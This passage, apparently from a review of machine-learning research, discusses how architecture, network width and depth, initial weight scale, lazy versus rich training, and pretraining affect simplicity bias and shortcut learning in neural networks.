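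Positional encodings give a transformer the location of each image patch. Without them, it can still detect an unusually bright patch but has trouble recognizing a shape spread over several patches. This may be why removing the encodings made the shortcut more dominant. If so, the change in architecture altered the relative difficulty of the features and did not necessarily strengthen the transformer's bias toward easy ones.

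Low learning rates helped here, but Barsbey and colleagues found that higher rates usually reduced reliance on a shortcut. Their data contained conflicting examples, which may explain the difference.

Smaller design choices also affect simplicity bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* found that smoother activation functions made pretrained image models lose sensitivity to fine detail much faster than to coarse patterns. Increasing the initial scale of a vision transformer's normalization layers instead reduced its preference for coarse patterns after fine-tuning.

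Activation functions provide the clearest evidence that architecture can change which feature a network uses. Shah and colleagues tested four standard ones and found that the choice made no difference, but *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* uses learned ones, each a curve made of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained a network from random weights with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on separate validation data. On collages of digits and photographs, different learned curves led networks to rely on different parts of the image, though they didn't completely remove the shortcut's influence.

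The outer loop can use validation data chosen to reward a particular feature. The experiment therefore shows that an architecture can favour the photograph, but not that someone could find such an architecture without knowing which feature to favour.

There is also evidence that some of the preference for simple functions exists before training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes earlier work that estimated how likely random weights are to produce each function that fits the training data. These estimates correlated well with how often SGD found each function. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites several studies of untrained networks as evidence that architecture alone can explain simplicity bias. It also cites studies that found transformers more biased toward simple functions than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. All of these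 studies concern the general preference for simple functions and don't test whether a random network that fits redundant data would ignore the harder feature.

### Depth and width

Hermann and colleagues trained ReLU networks of several depths and widths on data in which the shortcut was 85% accurate and 64 times as large as the core feature. The deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias.

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, suggest one possible reason. When a deep ReLU network starts from very small weights, its best direction for leaving the starting region favours one pattern in each of the deeper layers. In layer $\ell$, the strongest pattern is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as strong as any other, so at least twice as strong in layer 16. A deep network may therefore begin with fewer distinct patterns. The theorem doesn't show that the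 strongest pattern stays dominant, or that it is the shortcut.

The results so far give little reason to think that a wider network will use more features, even though it has room for them. Shah and colleagues' theorem still holds when the number of hidden units grows almost as fast as the square of the number of inputs. Such a network is overparameterized, meaning it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data.

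Zhang and colleagues show that the effect of width depends on the architecture. Adding units hardly changes how a linear network learns, but adding heads to a simplified attention layer shortens the pauses between stages. The simplest version of their argument for attention has each unit's weight $v$ growing at a rate $v^2$, so that

$$v(t)=\frac{1}{1/v(0)-t}$$

Suppose the two largest units start at 0.010 and 0.009. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.08. If the second starts at 0.0099 instead, it reaches 0.50 in that time. A wider layer has more random starting values, so the largest ones tend to be closer together and several units grow at once. But those units could all learn the same feature, in which case the layer learns faster without learning a wider variety of features.

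Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study width in a model with fixed random hidden weights and trained output weights. The labels depend only on a core feature, which is correlated with a second feature. With enough data, ordinary linear regression doesn't learn to use the second feature on average, but it does with a moderate penalty on large weights.

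They prove that a very wide random network behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even if training includes none. With $n$ examples, $d$ inputs per feature and no explicit penalty, the effective penalty is

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function and $\tilde\mu$ the nonlinear part. Width doesn't appear in the formula, so once the network is wide enough, widening it further doesn't remove the reliance. The effective penalty does depend on the activation function. With 400 inputs per feature and 2,000 examples, it is about 0.05 for tanh and 0.005 for a nearly linear function. In Bombari and Mondelli's simulations without an explicit penalty, the tanh network relied on the second feature, while the nearly linear one hardly did.

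### Networks that stay near their random start

Researchers call training lazy when a network's internal features hardly change and rich when the network learns new features for the task. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists the size of the starting weights, the learning rate and the output weights as factors that affect whether training is lazy or rich. Large starting weights tend to make training lazy because the network can fit the labels by changing those weights only slightly relative to their size.

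A small invented model shows how this could affect a redundant feature. Let the score for the correct label be the same on every example:

$$m=(u_1^2-v_1^2)+\tfrac12(u_2^2-v_2^2)$$

The first bracket is a strong feature's contribution to the score, and the second is the contribution of a feature half as strong. All four weights start at the same size, so the score starts at zero. Training uses the squared loss with very small steps and ends when the score reaches 1.

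| Starting size of each weight | Weaker feature's share of the final score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% |

In this model, when the starting weights are large (lazy training), the network's reliance on each feature grows in proportion to the square of the feature's strength. It relies four times as much on a feature that is twice as strong, so it still makes some use of the weaker one. When the starting weights are small (rich training), they have to grow many times over, and the stronger feature's faster growth compounds until the network makes almost no use of the weaker one.

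The theorems of Morwani and colleagues fit this pattern, since they prove complete invariance to the harder features only in the rich case.

But lazy training can use only the random features the network starts with. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* explains that in the lazy limit of infinite width, the network's starting point determines which functions it favours, and common architectures strongly favour simple ones. A complex feature may contribute almost nothing to the output.

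With rich training, a network can also learn a harder rule that it would miss with lazy training. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained networks to decide whether two inputs were the same. Rich networks learned the relation itself, while lazy ones relied on statistical associations and needed a lot of training data. However, these tasks contained no perfect shortcut, so the rich networks could still reduce their error by learning the harder rule.

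### Scaling random weights

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of the size of the starting weights. They chose random weights with two standard methods, Kaiming and Xavier, and multiplied them by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 10. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on data with one linear feature and many 7-slab features.

The scale of the starting weights didn't change which feature the network relied on. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51 in all eight cases with the linear feature scrambled, and 1.00 with the slabs scrambled. Multiplying every weight in such a network by 10 multiplies its initial output by about 100, so the test covered a roughly 10,000-fold range in initial output.

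This is good evidence that changing the starting scale alone doesn't help on this dataset, but weaker evidence against the lazy prediction in general. A hundred random units probably contain very little information about a 7-slab pattern along an unknown direction in 50 dimensions, so even lazy training would have had little to use. A wider network with an easier second feature, such as a 3-slab pattern, would test the prediction better.

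The structure of the starting weights also matters, not just their size. Zhang and colleagues found that linear networks can learn in stages even from large weights, provided those weights contain only a few independent patterns, so two networks whose starting weights are the same size can train differently.

### Starting from a trained network

Shah and colleagues did get a different result when they started from weights that already used the slabs. They trained one network on slabs alone until it was 100% accurate, then blended its weights with random ones in various proportions. Next, they put the linear feature in place of a slab that the network wasn't using and trained each blend on the new data.

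Before this second round of training, every blend that could predict the labels used only the slabs. Afterwards, blends with up to half their weight from the slab network relied only on the linear feature. Blends with more than half still relied partly on the slabs, though much less than before. Even the unblended slab network began to use the linear feature as well, possibly because its training loss was not yet zero.

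A network can keep using a harder feature on data where it would ignore that feature completely if trained from random weights. Extreme simplicity bias on that data therefore depends partly on the starting weights, not just on the architecture and the loss. But the starting weights had to favor the harder feature strongly, and the network still relied on it less once a simpler feature was available.

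Pretraining might provide such a head start. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from cats, using data in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The network trained from random weights relied on the animal's colour, while the one pretrained on ImageNet relied on the animal itself. This is direct evidence that the starting weights can change which feature wins, but ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, so the pretrained network had already learned much of what the task required. The training data also included some light cats and dark dogs, which conflicted with the colour cue.

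Results on Waterbirds are less encouraging. Hermann and colleagues trained a new output layer on a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They report that pretraining helped, but the network still relied more on backgrounds that were larger or clearer. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on birds with matching backgrounds, and it also relied heavily on the backgrounds. ImageNet photographs contain backgrounds as well as objects, so pretraining can make both easier to use.

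Under the description-length theory of Marty and colleagues, a complex rule takes fewer extra bits to describe if pretraining has already taught the network most of it. In the earlier example of a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, cutting those extra bits from 1,000 to 100 would lower the number of examples needed for the switch to the complex rule from about 3,500 to 350. On fully redundant data, however, the network switches only if pretraining makes the complex rule shorter to describe than the shortcut.

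The starting weights used for pretraining may also affect which features survive fine-tuning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) analyses both stages in simple linear networks similar to the invented model above. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let a network both reuse and refine its pretrained features, which helps when the new task needs only some of them.

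Very long pretraining could work against this. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that the bias can become extreme in the final stage of training, as the loss approaches zero. It hypothesizes that networks trained to a very small loss may therefore be harder to fine-tune for new tasks.
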